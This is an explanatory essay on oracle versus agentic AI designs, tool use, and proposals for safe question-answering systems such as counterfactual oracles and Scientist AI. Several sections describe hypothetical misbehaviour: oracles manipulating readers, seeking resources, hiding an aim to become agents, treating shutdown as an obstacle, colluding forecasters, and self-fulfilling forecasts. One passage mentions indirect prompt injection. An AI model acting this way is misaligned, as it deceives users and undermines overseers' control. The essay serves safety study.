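# Oracle and agentic AI designs, and what tool use adds to capability

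## AI systems that answer and AI systems that act

In writing about artificial intelligence, an oracle is an AI system whose only output is answers to questions. An agent, or agentic system, chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal, adjusting to what it observes. If a customer asks about a refund, an oracle can explain how to claim it, while an agent may issue it. A tool AI computes and displays information or options and leaves every action to a person. For example, a route planner lists several routes, and the driver chooses which one to take.

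The best-known classification comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which considers what forms a very capable AI might take. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15* (2014), a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, sets out his four types. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts autonomously in the world, in pursuit of objectives that may be long-range. A tool does not pursue goals. These definitions also cover ordinary systems, so a pocket calculator is a narrow oracle, and an AI that held an ordinary office job would count as a sovereign.

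Bostrom's oracle could be either a tool with no goals or a rational agent constrained to act only by answering. Both would return the same sort of text. The word "oracle" therefore describes a system's output but not how it works inside, and much of the disagreement over oracles starts from that ambiguity.

### Training on text and training on outcomes

Almost everything now called an AI agent runs on a large language model, which is trained in two ways. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task repeatedly, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a reward, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

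Developers train agents by rewarding outcomes, rather than by showing them what to do, because examples are scarce, according to *Beyond Pipelines*, a survey of how developers build agents (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025). The internet is full of questions and answers but has few records of the whole procedure that leads from one to the other, and paying people to write out every search and revision behind a research report would cost too much. Checking a result often takes less work, as when a program is run against its tests. Training looks for the model parameters θ that maximize the expected value of R(τ), where τ is a complete attempt, from the first step to the final answer, and R(τ) is its reward. This objective doesn't include how a person would have done the task, so the model can find methods that no one demonstrated, including better ones. Training also favors whatever gets the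 result, which is one way that a system that began by predicting text can acquire something like a goal.

### Three properties behind the word "agentic"

In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) reviewed research up to August 2026 and found that writers use "more agentic" for at least four different changes: a stronger model, richer software around it, a longer task, or a more consequential environment. None of these implies another. When comparing oracles with agents, it is useful to separate goals inside the model, access to tools, and freedom from human approval.

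Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system selects its outputs for their effects on the world. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) judge it by behavior alone, and they expect economic pressure to turn tools into agents. A chess program works toward checkmate whatever its opponent does, and an observer can record that pattern without supposing that the program wants to win. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) divides agency into narrower properties. A system may hold the same preferences across unrelated tasks, it may change strategy when its first attempt at a goal fails, and it may proceed on reasonable assumptions instead of stopping to ask. The first two properties concern goals, but the third concerns oversight, and its inclusion shows how easily these properties are confused.

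Access to tools determines what a system can affect. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "affordances" for the range of actions open to a system, and gives the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world. A language model's affordances come mostly from tool use, in which the model calls outside software, such as a search engine or a payment service, and receives the result. A read-only tool returns information without changing anything outside a disposable workspace, while a state-changing tool alters something beyond that workspace, such as a file, an account balance or a colleague's inbox.

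Developers choose how much an agent can do without approval. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) illustrate this in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* with an imaginary agent whose model, tools and task stay the same while its autonomy changes. The user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At the lowest of the paper's five levels, the user plans the research and opens the browser, while the agent suggests search terms and summarizes a report on demand. Two levels up, the agent draws up the plan, carries it out, and consults the user about which literature deserves a closer look. The agent is equally capable at both levels. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines an agent as autonomous when nobody retains authority over its behavior, wherever its goals came from.

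Each property can occur without the others. A chess program that only displays its chosen move, leaving a player to decide whether to make it, has a goal but no tools or independence. A language model that runs one catalog search whenever a clerk presses a button has a tool but little of the other properties. Grace imagines an AI with only independence, which continually reads scientific papers and writes accurate popular books without trying to bring about any particular result. Feng and colleagues give a simpler example, an agent that processes calculations in the background all day, unsupervised, with a calculator as its only tool.

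*Computing with Agentic Oracles* (Wang, 2026) defines part of this separation mathematically. An ordinary oracle answers a query *q* by sampling from a fixed probability distribution D(*q*), so identical queries may get different answers, but the probabilities stay the same. An agentic oracle can also have a hidden state *h*, which carries over from one call to the next, and access to an environment, such as a folder of files or a database, whose state is *e*. Its response then depends on *q*, *h* and *e*, so the probabilities for the same query can change between calls.

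Wang calls an oracle agentic if it has either of two capabilities. With goal-directed control, it breaks a goal into parts, poses queries to itself, evaluates partial results, revises its plan and decides when to stop, and it can do all of this with no environment to work on. With environment access, it can read or change outside resources, even if its internal control is very simple. In every case the caller sees only a question going in and an answer coming out. (Wang's "oracle" is broader than the definition given earlier. A system that can edit the database while it prepares its answer is an agent that also answers.)

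Wang notes that deployed systems often combine the two capabilities. Grace's guide suggests a reason why goals and independence would also occur together: the less a person directs a machine, the more it generally has to direct itself. The properties are separable, but anyone who removes the approval step will usually want a system that can keep to a goal without approval.

### How a model uses a tool

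A language model produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, documentation from the developer of the Claude models, is blunt about this: "The model never runs anything on its own." The running falls to the scaffold, the ordinary program around a model that passes it inputs, runs its tool calls and returns the results. A single use of a tool goes like this:

1. The scaffold sends the model the user's question along with a list of tools, giving the name of each and the inputs it takes.
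2. The model replies with a structured call. In the example in Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the call names a weather-lookup tool and supplies one argument, the location "San Francisco, CA".
3. The scaffold extracts the argument and runs the lookup. The model never receives the lookup program itself.
4. The scaffold adds the result to the model's context, meaning the text that the model takes as input, and sends back the whole exchange so far.
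5. The model decides again. It can write another call, which sends the process back to step 3, or it can finish. Here it finishes, and reports 15 degrees Celsius and partly cloudy skies.

An agent working on a long task gathers context, acts and observes the outcome many times. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which calls the scaffold a "harness", distinguishes an agent from a prompt or a fixed workflow by this repetition.

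According to Anthropic, a model without tools has no access to today's prices or a private database. It can describe sending an email, but it needs a tool to send one. Summarizing, translating and answering general-knowledge questions require no tools.

Such a system affects the world only through step 3, so a developer can restrict it there without changing the model. To keep the system read-only, the developer leaves the purchasing tool off the list and has the scaffold refuse any call to it. To require approval, the developer has the scaffold pause before it runs a purchase.

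### One request at five access levels

An AI system's access can increase through five levels while the model stays the same. The system can answer without tools, answer with read-only tools, propose actions for approval, act without approval, or act while exchanging information with other systems. Suppose a dishwasher has stopped draining and its owner types, "Find a replacement part and order it."

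A system that can only answer questions can identify the drain pump as the likely fault, suggest a part number and explain where to buy one. It cannot place the order or look anything up, so the part number may be out of date or invented, and any price is a guess. The answer can do damage only if the owner acts on it, which is some protection, but not much for an owner who knows nothing about pumps. Users can also get around the restriction. Bengio and colleagues, who propose a question-answering system without goals called Scientist AI, acknowledge that a user could turn even this system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and telling it what happened.

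Read-only tools let the same model open the manufacturer's manual, check the part number against the model plate, and compare today's prices at several shops. This improves the answer, and the owner still makes the purchase. But reading carries risks. Zhu and Cai point out that a read operation can disclose sensitive material to the model. For example, a search of the owner's mailbox for the original receipt may also return unrelated private emails. When the model searches the web, the search engine's operator sees the search terms. A shop can also use indirect prompt injection, which means putting text on its web page to steer any AI that reads it, so that the system recommends that shop's pump.

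At the next level, the system proposes actions for approval. It fills the basket, shows the owner the part, seller, price and delivery address, and waits, so the owner has a chance to catch a wrong order. How well this works depends on the person and the prompt. Zhu and Cai describe approval requests that come too often, are too technical to follow, or arrive after the decision that mattered, and people who habitually click yes. If the wrong pump is already in the basket and the system has confidently stated that it fits, most owners will probably order it. Asking about every small step doesn't solve this, because it can use up whatever time the owner hoped to save.

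A system that acts alone places the order with the owner's saved card and reports back afterward. Its errors take effect before anyone sees them, whereas a mistake by an ordinary oracle usually means the user has to ask one more question. Some actions repeat their effect each time they run, so if the shop's site stalls and the system retries, two pumps may arrive. A series of steps can also add up to something the owner would never have allowed, even though each step was within the rules. Wang calls the worst case goal loss, in which a goal that was within reach before an action is out of reach after it, unless the system can get back to an earlier state. An example is spending the whole repair budget on a pump that doesn't fit, from a seller that takes no returns.

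The chance of at least one error grows with the number of orders a system places. If it gets each order right with probability *p*, and its failures are independent, it gets *k* orders in a row right with probability *p* to the power *k*. At 95 percent per order, it gets twenty in a row right only about 36 percent of the time. This may not matter to a household replacing one pump, but it would matter to a repair firm that places many orders. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and autonomy scales, notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

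At the last level, the system also exchanges information with other AI systems. It might check with a parts-matching agent whether the pump fits, negotiate the price with the seller's agent, and book a courier through a third. Common protocols support this, including Agent2Agent, which Google announced in 2025 to let agents from different developers find one another and hand over tasks. Zhu and Cai stress that such a protocol guarantees little. Authentication can confirm whose agent is communicating, but not that the agent is competent or that its claims are true, and a task may be marked "completed" even though the owner has no pump. Agreement between two agents is weaker evidence than it seems if both rely on the same faulty parts list. The owner also has no authority over most of the systems involved.

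Moving up this scale adds tools, then removes approval, then adds contact with outside systems. The scale doesn't measure goal-directedness, so a system at any of the five levels may be strongly goal-directed or hardly at all. Bostrom thought that each of his types could more or less emulate the others. If he was right, the owner of an oracle mostly gives up time and labor, since a person has to read each answer, carry it out and report what happened. Whether that loss is small or crippling, and how much danger the restriction avoids, are empirical questions. Answering them requires measuring how much capability and risk each access level adds when the model stays the same.

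## Arguments about whether an answer-only system would be safe

Researchers were arguing about the safety of oracles years before anyone had a capable one to test. Most of their arguments concern AI far more capable than people and have the general form "if a system is extremely good at whatever its developers selected it for, it will behave in certain ways." Such an argument can show that a design is dangerous if the premises hold, but it doesn't show that a real system meets them, which is usually what researchers disagree about.

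### The case for an oracle, and its authors' doubts

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom saw no strong reason to treat human intelligence as an upper limit for machines. They also observed that controlling a very capable system with flawed goals had proven harder than expected, so they examined the narrower problem of controlling an oracle. An oracle is attractive because a person decides what to do with each answer, whatever goals the system has.

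This depends on the reader being able to judge the answer, and the first doubt raised in the paper is whether readers can. A system that knows a lot about its readers could choose an answer for its persuasive effect on them, and a skillfully misled reader doesn't know that anything is wrong.

Another doubt is that if training produces a system whose goal is to answer well, that system would benefit from more computing power, more data and a more predictable world. For example, a system that has to forecast the price of wheat every month would do very well if the price stopped moving. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay on gwern.net, lists some related problems: an oracle might steer its users toward easy, useless questions, or change the world so that its questions are easier to answer.

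The resource argument depends on the assumption that the system's goal extends beyond the current question. In 2012, a reader of a related discussion pointed out that an oracle has no motive to influence later questions if its goal covers only the current one. Another reader replied that many copies of the system might coordinate, each making the others' predictions come true. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

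### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He objected that the institute pictured an oracle as an agent trapped in a box, with goals that people would have to contain by force, and he proposed a system without goals instead.

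Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best. The program does not optimize for drivers following its advice, so it has no incentive to trick them. He generalized this into two procedures that both start by calculating which action A would maximize some parameter P, given a fixed data set D. An agent then executes A, while a tool reports A to the user, along with its likely consequences and other actions that scored well. Programmers can choose to have software report A instead of executing it wherever they can separate that step from the calculation, and Karnofsky thought that nearly all modern software allowed this separation.

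*Tools versus agents*, a restatement from the same year, illustrates the benefit. An AI asked to prevent human suffering comes up with two plans: kill all humans, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. If the first plan scores higher, an agent carries it out, whereas a tool shows its user both plans and the user has a chance to reject the first.

Some critics had told Karnofsky that scoring options well requires collecting data, which is already a kind of action. He answered that a tool treats its data as fixed, except perhaps for a few safe ways to look things up, and can explain why it recommends collecting more. Others expected any self-improving AI to become an agent, but he thought a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and come out a better tool.

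He also rejected an older argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of this part of the critique, quotes Yudkowsky's claim that an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think", because picking a brilliant answer out of all possible answers itself requires optimization. Karnofsky found this vague and argued that ordinary software also searches for good answers, yet works well as a tool.

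Much of Yudkowsky's long reply, later in 2012, concerns the reporting step. "Show the user the plan" is simple in English, but a program needs a way to measure how good a report is. If it measures how accurate the user's beliefs are after reading, the program selects its output for its effect on a person's mind. If it measures how well things turn out for the user, a false report may score higher than a true one. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease and the system answers that he will certainly die soon. The patient ends his life in despair, so the report was accurate and the disease is gone at no cost.

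He also doubted that people could check the plans that mattered most. The user in the suffering example can veto the murderous plan because it is labeled as murderous, but other plans are harder to check. The full explanation for a pawn move recommended by the chess computer Deep Blue is a tree of billions of move sequences. If a tool proposes a DNA sequence for a cancer-curing protein, its users cannot confirm for themselves that the protein will fold as promised.

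Yudkowsky also rejected a route planner as a model for a general problem solver. It took mathematicians and programmers about 15 years to prove that some position of a Rubik's Cube needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce an algorithm that solves any position in 20. A tool that improved on such work would have to do original research and write new programs, all within the step that Karnofsky called "calculate".

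The two positions were closer than the tone of the exchange suggests. A shorter reply in the comments on Karnofsky's critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, grants that tools may be somewhat safer than agents. But it argues that calling a system a tool does little to make it safe, because getting the mathematics right for a tool isn't much easier than for an agent.

Karnofsky later moved closer to his critics' view. He gave two technical reasons in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), written for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. First, reinforcement learning might make an effective agent easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Second, he had assumed that people would be able to inspect a tool's reasoning, but deep learning made it very hard to see how a program reached its result. He still thought the tool approach had potential,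 but saw a greater risk that it would be infeasible.

According to a retrospective comment in *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, both camps were fairly wrong, since AI had become far more general than the tool camp expected while remaining "extremely non-agentic". Developers have since turned language models into agents, so the second observation is out of date. Their approach partly supports each side. Karnofsky was right that execution can be a separate step, since a scaffold can either display a purchase the model proposes or execute it. But developers did not write the model's internal calculation as a readable list of options and scores. Training shaped the plan and its explanation together, and removing the power to execute the plan does not make the explanation honest.

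### Would the best plan be to build an agent?

In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), Armstrong drew the more radical conclusion that for almost any goal, the best plan a tool could find is to run the tool itself as an agent that pursues the goal. The best plan makes the most effective use of the controller's available resources, which include the tool as well as money, energy and influence. A highly capable tool may be the most valuable of these resources, and the more capable it is, the better the plan of running it as an agent becomes.

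The plan need not be so explicit. It might be a complicated scheme that produces an agent as a side effect, or one that leads the controller to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice, which would have much the same result.

One reader objected that a tool does nothing by default, and that a tool told to complete a finite task and stop would violate that instruction if it created an agent that carries on. Armstrong replied that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, and the plan may still turn it into an agent. The reader still disagreed, comparing the tool to Google Maps, which doesn't give the route to Timbuktu to someone who asks for the way to Tunbridge Wells.

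Another reader asked where a tool ends and an agent begins, and saw little value in predicting how undefined systems would fail. The reader also expected future tools to be developed from earlier tools that had never turned themselves into agents. Armstrong accepted that there is no sharp line between the two concepts. He said he could construct a toy case in which a tool's top-ranked plan was to turn itself into an agent, and that the real question was how far that case generalized.

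The argument that an answer-only system might recommend being made into an agent applies only to systems that can include themselves among the available resources. A route planner can't make this recommendation because it has no representation of itself, but a language model can because it was trained on a lot of text about AI agents. If a repair firm asks a language model for the cheapest way to reorder parts, it may well answer that an AI agent should place the orders, and this could be sound advice.

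In that form, the conclusion is much weaker than the title. The argument shows that a certain plan would rank first, but a program can rank a plan first without doing anything to bring it about, and the firm can reject the plan. Armstrong adds that a tool might conceal its aim of becoming an agent, but he says this depends on the preferences its developers gave it. A tool with preferences about whether people adopt its plans already has the property that Karnofsky wanted to leave out.

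People may turn an answer-only system into an agent without any encouragement. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's critique said it was routine to write something that answers a question, wait until the answers are reliable, and then let it act with as little human input as possible. Competition gives companies another reason to make this change.

### Long tasks and "wanting"

Karnofsky's tool depends on keeping goals out of the system. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* (2023), Nate Soares of MIRI argued that this is very hard beyond a certain level of competence. He uses "wanting" only to describe behavior. A system wants an outcome if it keeps steering toward it from many starting points and past many obstacles. An ordinary blender doesn't want to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and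 plugged itself in, people would reasonably start to describe it as having a goal.

Long tasks in the real world involve unexpected problems. To finish one, a system has to notice when its plan has failed and find another way to reach the same target. This behavior counts as wanting by Soares's definition, and he admits that the connection between finishing long tasks and wanting feels almost tautological to him. He also claims, with less argument, that the target may not be the one the developers trained for. Natural selection favored humans who left descendants, but humans came to want good meals and the admiration of friends, and they later invented birth control. A system with a target its developers didn't intend would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

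If a system needs goals to complete long tasks, restricting it to answers does not prevent it from having goals, because answering some questions is a long task. A good answer to "How could this city halve its flood damage?" might take weeks of research and several failed models.

Critics in the discussion that followed thought Soares's definition of wanting was too broad. If a user asks a language model how to get X despite a list of obstacles, and the model's good answers are fed to machinery that acts on them, the combined system wants X by Soares's standard. But its target would change with the prompt. A defender of Soares agreed that such a system would be very safe but maintained that it still counted as wanting X. The two sides were by then describing the same machine and disagreed mainly about the word "wanting". The argument that such systems are dangerous depends on a less supported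 claim, that their targets persist when the instructions change.

It also matters which part of the system the claim is about. A model may have no lasting goal of its own, while a scaffold that repeatedly prompts it for the next step makes the whole system pursue one persistently. A persistent user can have the same effect, as with Scientist AI. This is somewhat reassuring for an oracle, because the persistence then comes from ordinary software or from the user, where a developer can find it.

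Some long tasks may not require much rerouting. One commenter accepted the argument for planning, where events keep disrupting the plan, but was unsure that it held for design. A critic quoted under *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* discussed one of Soares's examples, writing a long series of books with foreshadowing. The critic argued that a writer can decide what will happen, write it down, and then plant the hints, without any single step being especially long. This critic expected more powerful systems to be more likely to want things, but thought that Soares overstated the link.

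Another critic tried to turn the dispute into a bet. He gave a 70 percent chance that by December 2025 AI would write novels that judges preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookstore. If that happened, he gave an 85 percent chance that systems about as tool-like as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, could do it. The bet was difficult because it was unclear what "tool-like" meant and how to measure it. Both sides expect AI to succeed at long tasks, so success can't settle the question without a measure of how tool-like the system is.

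### Forecasts that make themselves come true

A developer might try to avoid these problems by building an oracle that aims only to be accurate, but some answers change the facts they describe. Economists and computer scientists call this performative prediction. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) gives the examples of inflation forecasts, which change what consumers buy, and crime forecasts, which change where police patrol.

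A bank run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money because they expect others to do so, makes the problem precise. Suppose an oracle publishes the probability of a run on a certain bank. If it announces less than 50 percent, depositors stay calm and a run follows 5 percent of the time. If it announces more than 50 percent, they panic and a run follows 98 percent of the time. Write *p* for the announced probability and *q* for the probability of a run once depositors have heard the announcement. Scoring a run as 1 and no run as 0, the expected squared error is

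*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*².

| Announced probability | Probability of a run afterward | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.0475 |
| 30% | 5% | 0.1100 |
| 60% | 98% | 0.1640 |
| 98% | 98% | 0.0196 |

Two of these forecasts, 5 percent and 98 percent, are fixed points, meaning they remain correct after people have heard them. At a fixed point *p* equals *q*, and the error simplifies to *q*(1 − *q*), which shrinks as the outcome gets closer to certain. Because 98 percent is closer to certainty than 5 percent, its error is less than half as large. A system selected for realized accuracy would therefore forecast a 98 percent chance of panic, and the forecast would cause the panic.

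The system can cause a bank run without lying or intending to harm the bank. If depositors ran only 1 percent of the time after hearing that a run was unlikely, that forecast's error would be 0.0099, and the same system would give it and keep depositors calm. The scoring favors whichever outcome is easier to predict, whether or not it is the better one.

Sometimes the best-scoring forecast is inaccurate. Suppose instead that the probability of a run is 30 percent plus half of whatever the oracle announces. The only accurate forecast is then 60 percent, which has an expected squared error of 0.24. If the oracle announces 100 percent, the true probability rises to 80 percent, so the forecast is off by 20 percentage points, but its expected squared error falls to 0.20.

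Squared error is a proper scoring rule, which means that honest reporting earns the best expected score as long as the report doesn't affect the outcome. In *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* (2023), Oesterheld et al. studied what happens when it does. They proved that the best-scoring reports generally differ from the forecaster's beliefs, and in their toy simulations the gap was often larger than 5 to 10 percent. They could design rules that bring the best report as close as desired to a fixed point for yes-or-no questions where the forecast has limited influence, but they proved that no rule can do this for questions with more than two outcomes.

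How training uses the outcomes makes a large difference. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* considers an oracle that adjusts its prediction to fit the world but doesn't optimize the prediction's effect on the world, and suggests that training on historical data could produce such an oracle. In the bank example, it might start at 30 percent, observe that runs are rare, and settle at 5 percent. If it started at 60 percent, it would settle at 98 percent, so it can end up predicting and causing a panic without optimizing for one. In the discussion of *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a participant suggested that a case with a single fixed point is probably safer, because no other prediction would be self-fulfilling.

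The full danger therefore arises only when people act on a forecast, training rewards results observed after they have acted, and the system can work out its own influence. A model that learns to predict text written years ago doesn't meet the second condition, because its outputs can't change that text. A model trained by reinforcement learning on live forecasts could meet all three. Bengio and colleagues also have to deal with forecasts that can influence their own outcomes in their Scientist AI, even though its predictor is meant to have no goals.

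Open-ended answers make the problem worse. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that an oracle that can phrase its answer freely may find wording that helps the answer come true. But people who ask about future risks usually want a warning that helps them prevent what it predicts.

### An oracle scored only when nobody reads the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed two designs meant to work even for an arbitrarily intelligent oracle. As a worst case, they assumed that at least one of the oracle's possible answers would manipulate people into giving it more control, and that it would prefer that result to any reward for honest work.

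Switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer would remove the motive to manipulate, but also any motive to be right. The counterfactual oracle gets around this by scoring a few answers that people never see:

1. People ask about something measurable, such as a company's profit next quarter, and specify where the true figure will come from.
2. The oracle gives its answer.
3. A random process decides, with a small probability, to hide the answer. This is called an erasure.
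4. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits for the true figure, compares it with the answer, and gives the oracle its reward.

The reward is *R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*), where *F* is the true figure, *o* is the oracle's answer, *S* is a proper scoring rule, and *I* is 1 if the answer is erased unread and 0 otherwise. Only erased answers are scored, so the oracle does best by reporting the expected value of *F* given that nobody reads the answer. Persuasive wording can't raise the reward, which is fixed at zero whenever someone reads the answer. If a bank with no published forecast suffers a run 5 percent of the time, the oracle answers 5 percent, even if publishing a forecast of a run would predictably cause a panic.

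*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same result using a diagram of causes and effects in the system. No path in the diagram runs from the actual state of the world to the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. After an erasure, each company earned a fixed base profit. When the prediction was public, the company earned 70 percent of its base profit plus 60 percent of the predicted figure, as though investors had reacted to the news. With a base profit of 6, the network learned to predict 6, and the company then earned 7.8. The network's error on unread predictions fell to zero, while its error on published ones did not. (The prediction that would have come true on publication is 10.5, since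 70 percent of 6 plus 60 percent of 10.5 is 10.5.)

The experiment shows the main limit on the oracle's usefulness. The oracle predicts what would happen if it gave no answer, but its users receive the answer and can act on it. This may be what they need from a warning, since a city wants to know how bad a flood will be if nobody prepares. But an investor who wants next quarter's actual profit gets the wrong number, and the error grows as more people trust the oracle.

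The oracle also learns slowly, because it learns only from erased answers, which its users have to do without. Questions must have results that a machine can check. To ask whether a medical treatment works, people must be prepared to test it after an erasure, without seeing the answer. They also can't respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer, which brings the original problem back.

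*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures occur only in an imagined "planning world" that the system uses to work out its answer. Users therefore lose no answers, but the result depends on how faithfully that world is built.

### An oracle that picks from a short list

The low-bandwidth oracle limits what the system can express. People draw up a list of answers, leave out anything that might be dangerous to read, and let the oracle choose one. In the extreme case the list contains only "yes" and "no". People read the choice, act on it, observe the result and give the reward. If the question is which stock will do best over the next week, the reward might be

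*R* = (*n* − *r*)/(*n* − 1),

where *n* is the number of stocks on the list and *r* is the chosen stock's rank at the end of the week. The best performer earns 1 and the worst earns 0. With 11 stocks, choosing the third-best earns 0.8.

An oracle that can only choose from a list of options people wrote loses most of its value, because it can't propose a treatment, design or explanation that nobody had thought of. Armstrong and O'Rourke show that careful scoring can still get useful work out of it. For example, a funder could ask the oracle which of several research projects is most promising, fund its choice along with another project drawn at random, and base the oracle's reward on how much better its choice turns out. The method works even if the funder's judgment of "better" is subjective, but it requires funding a project that nobody recommended.

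An oracle's reward must cover only one answer at a time. An oracle that valued its total reward over many questions could give answers that are individually harmless but dangerous together. Using several oracles raises the same difficulty. Suppose people trust messages of up to 5 bits, which allow 32 possible answers, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. This is safe if they can verify and reward the first half before requesting the second. Otherwise, each oracle could supply half of a harmful message.

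Limiting an oracle to a short list of answers does not prevent self-fulfilling answers, because people read the answer before it is scored. In the bank example, an oracle limited to "run" and "no run" would be right 98 percent of the time if it said "run" and 95 percent of the time if it said "no run", so it would say "run" and still cause the panic. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking the oracle only questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it, but this requires someone to know in advance which questions those are.

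*Joint Scoring Rules* describes a newer approach that lets people read the forecasts and makes two forecasters compete. Each forecaster's score depends on how far it beats its rival, so their scores always sum to zero. Steering the world toward a more predictable outcome would help both equally, so neither would gain from it. The approach works only if the forecasters don't collude, a limitation it shares with using multiple low-bandwidth oracles.

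All of these remedies change what the oracle's reward depends on, and they assume that the oracle pursues reward. Soares's less supported claim, that training can instill a goal other than the intended one, challenges that assumption. An oracle that had acquired another goal during training could give a misleading answer whenever doing so served that goal better, even if it lost the reward for accuracy. The short list would still limit what it could express, but erasures would no longer give it a reason to be honest.

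## A formal safety case for a predictor without goals

Armstrong and O'Rorke tried to make an oracle safe by controlling what earns it a reward. Scientist AI is a proposed question-answering system with no goals, so it would have nothing to gain from a misleading answer. Bengio and colleagues described it in February 2025 in a paper without equations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) added the mathematics, deriving an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor.

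In the original proposal, Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways to affect the world, and goals. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, has no goals by design, and can affect the world only by giving probabilities. They count a system as having a goal if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. By this standard, a classifier trained only to fit its observations has no goal, but giving one class double weight would introduce a preference.

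The short-term plan is to adapt an existing language model to check the outputs of other systems. The long-term plan is to build a model from scratch, because a model that learns to imitate human writing may also learn to imitate human drives such as self-preservation.

### From documents to probabilities

A step called contextualization separates facts from claims in Scientist AI's training data. It records only direct measurements, the results of running a program, and proven statements as facts. Almost everything else becomes a record that someone said something, with the source and date. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upward becomes a record that its FAQ stated this in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false. The method also handles sentences that are neither true nor false, such as "Hello!", which becomes "Yoshua Bengio said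 'Hello!'"

The predictor treats the claim itself as a latent variable, meaning something it must estimate because nobody has observed it directly. Whenever a record says that A asserted X, a companion model called the Explainer must list "X is true" among the possible reasons for the assertion. It can also list others, such as A's intentions. To find out whether X is true, users ask about X itself, because asking what A would say only gets a prediction of A's words.

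The predictor learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior. This is the set of probabilities that results from starting with initial beliefs, called the prior, and revising them in light of the data. For a theory *T* and data *D*, Bayes' rule says that

P(*T* | *D*) is proportional to P(*T*) × P(*D* | *T*).

A theory gains probability if it made the data likely. Suppose a drug has a 20 percent prior probability of working, and a trial would report success 80 percent of the time if the drug works and 10 percent if it doesn't. One reported success raises the probability that the drug works to 67 percent, and a second, independent success raises it to 94 percent. But if the second report copied the first, the probability stays at 67 percent. A predictor can distinguish an independent report from a copy only if its data shows who said what, which is the purpose of contextualization.

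In Scientist AI, the theories are causal models of the world, and the prior favors those with short descriptions. Bengio and colleagues write *P*ₙ for the posterior after *n* records and *Q* for the neural network that approximates it. The network can answer a question immediately, or it can average over several explanations proposed by the Explainer, as a mathematician might judge a conjecture better after seeing a sketch of its proof. Training minimizes the loss *J*, a measure of error that is zero only when *Q* matches *P*ₙ on every question.

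In this safety case, a predictor is "honest" if its answers depend only on the prior, the data and the type of model, and not on the effects those answers will have. An honest predictor can still be wrong if its data is poor or it has too little computing power.

Nobody has published a complete method for contextualization, which is the weak point of this step. The 2026 paper lists requirements that a method must meet. It also assumes that "X is true" will keep its ordinary meaning inside the network, even in fields such as politics or history where nearly all the data consists of claims. The paper argues that one underlying fact explains many people's statements more compactly than a separate explanation for each, and it recommends testing this with paraphrases, translations and contradictions.

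### Training that ignores consequences

The central requirement is consequence-invariant training, which means that nothing in the training process may reward, penalize, rank or select a predictor because of the effects of deploying its answers. This applies to the loss, the rule for updating the network, and the choice of which saved version to keep.

The rule excludes most of the methods developers now use after pretraining, including reinforcement learning that rewards a model for bringing about some result in the world. It also excludes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and the model learns to produce answers they rate highly, because the reward depends on an answer's effect on the rater. The rule even forbids choosing between saved versions of a model by the errors they made after release. A company that withdrew a version because customers disliked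 its answers, as is normal commercial practice, would break the rule.

Ordinary pretraining on a fixed body of text doesn't reward a model for the consequences of its predictions. Bengio and colleagues still choose not to start from a pretrained language model, because they are concerned that it could imitate human drives.

The predictor may still learn to predict consequences, including those of its own answers, but the actual results of those answers can't influence the current round of training. If people later observe a result, they may add it to the dataset for a new round as an ordinary record.

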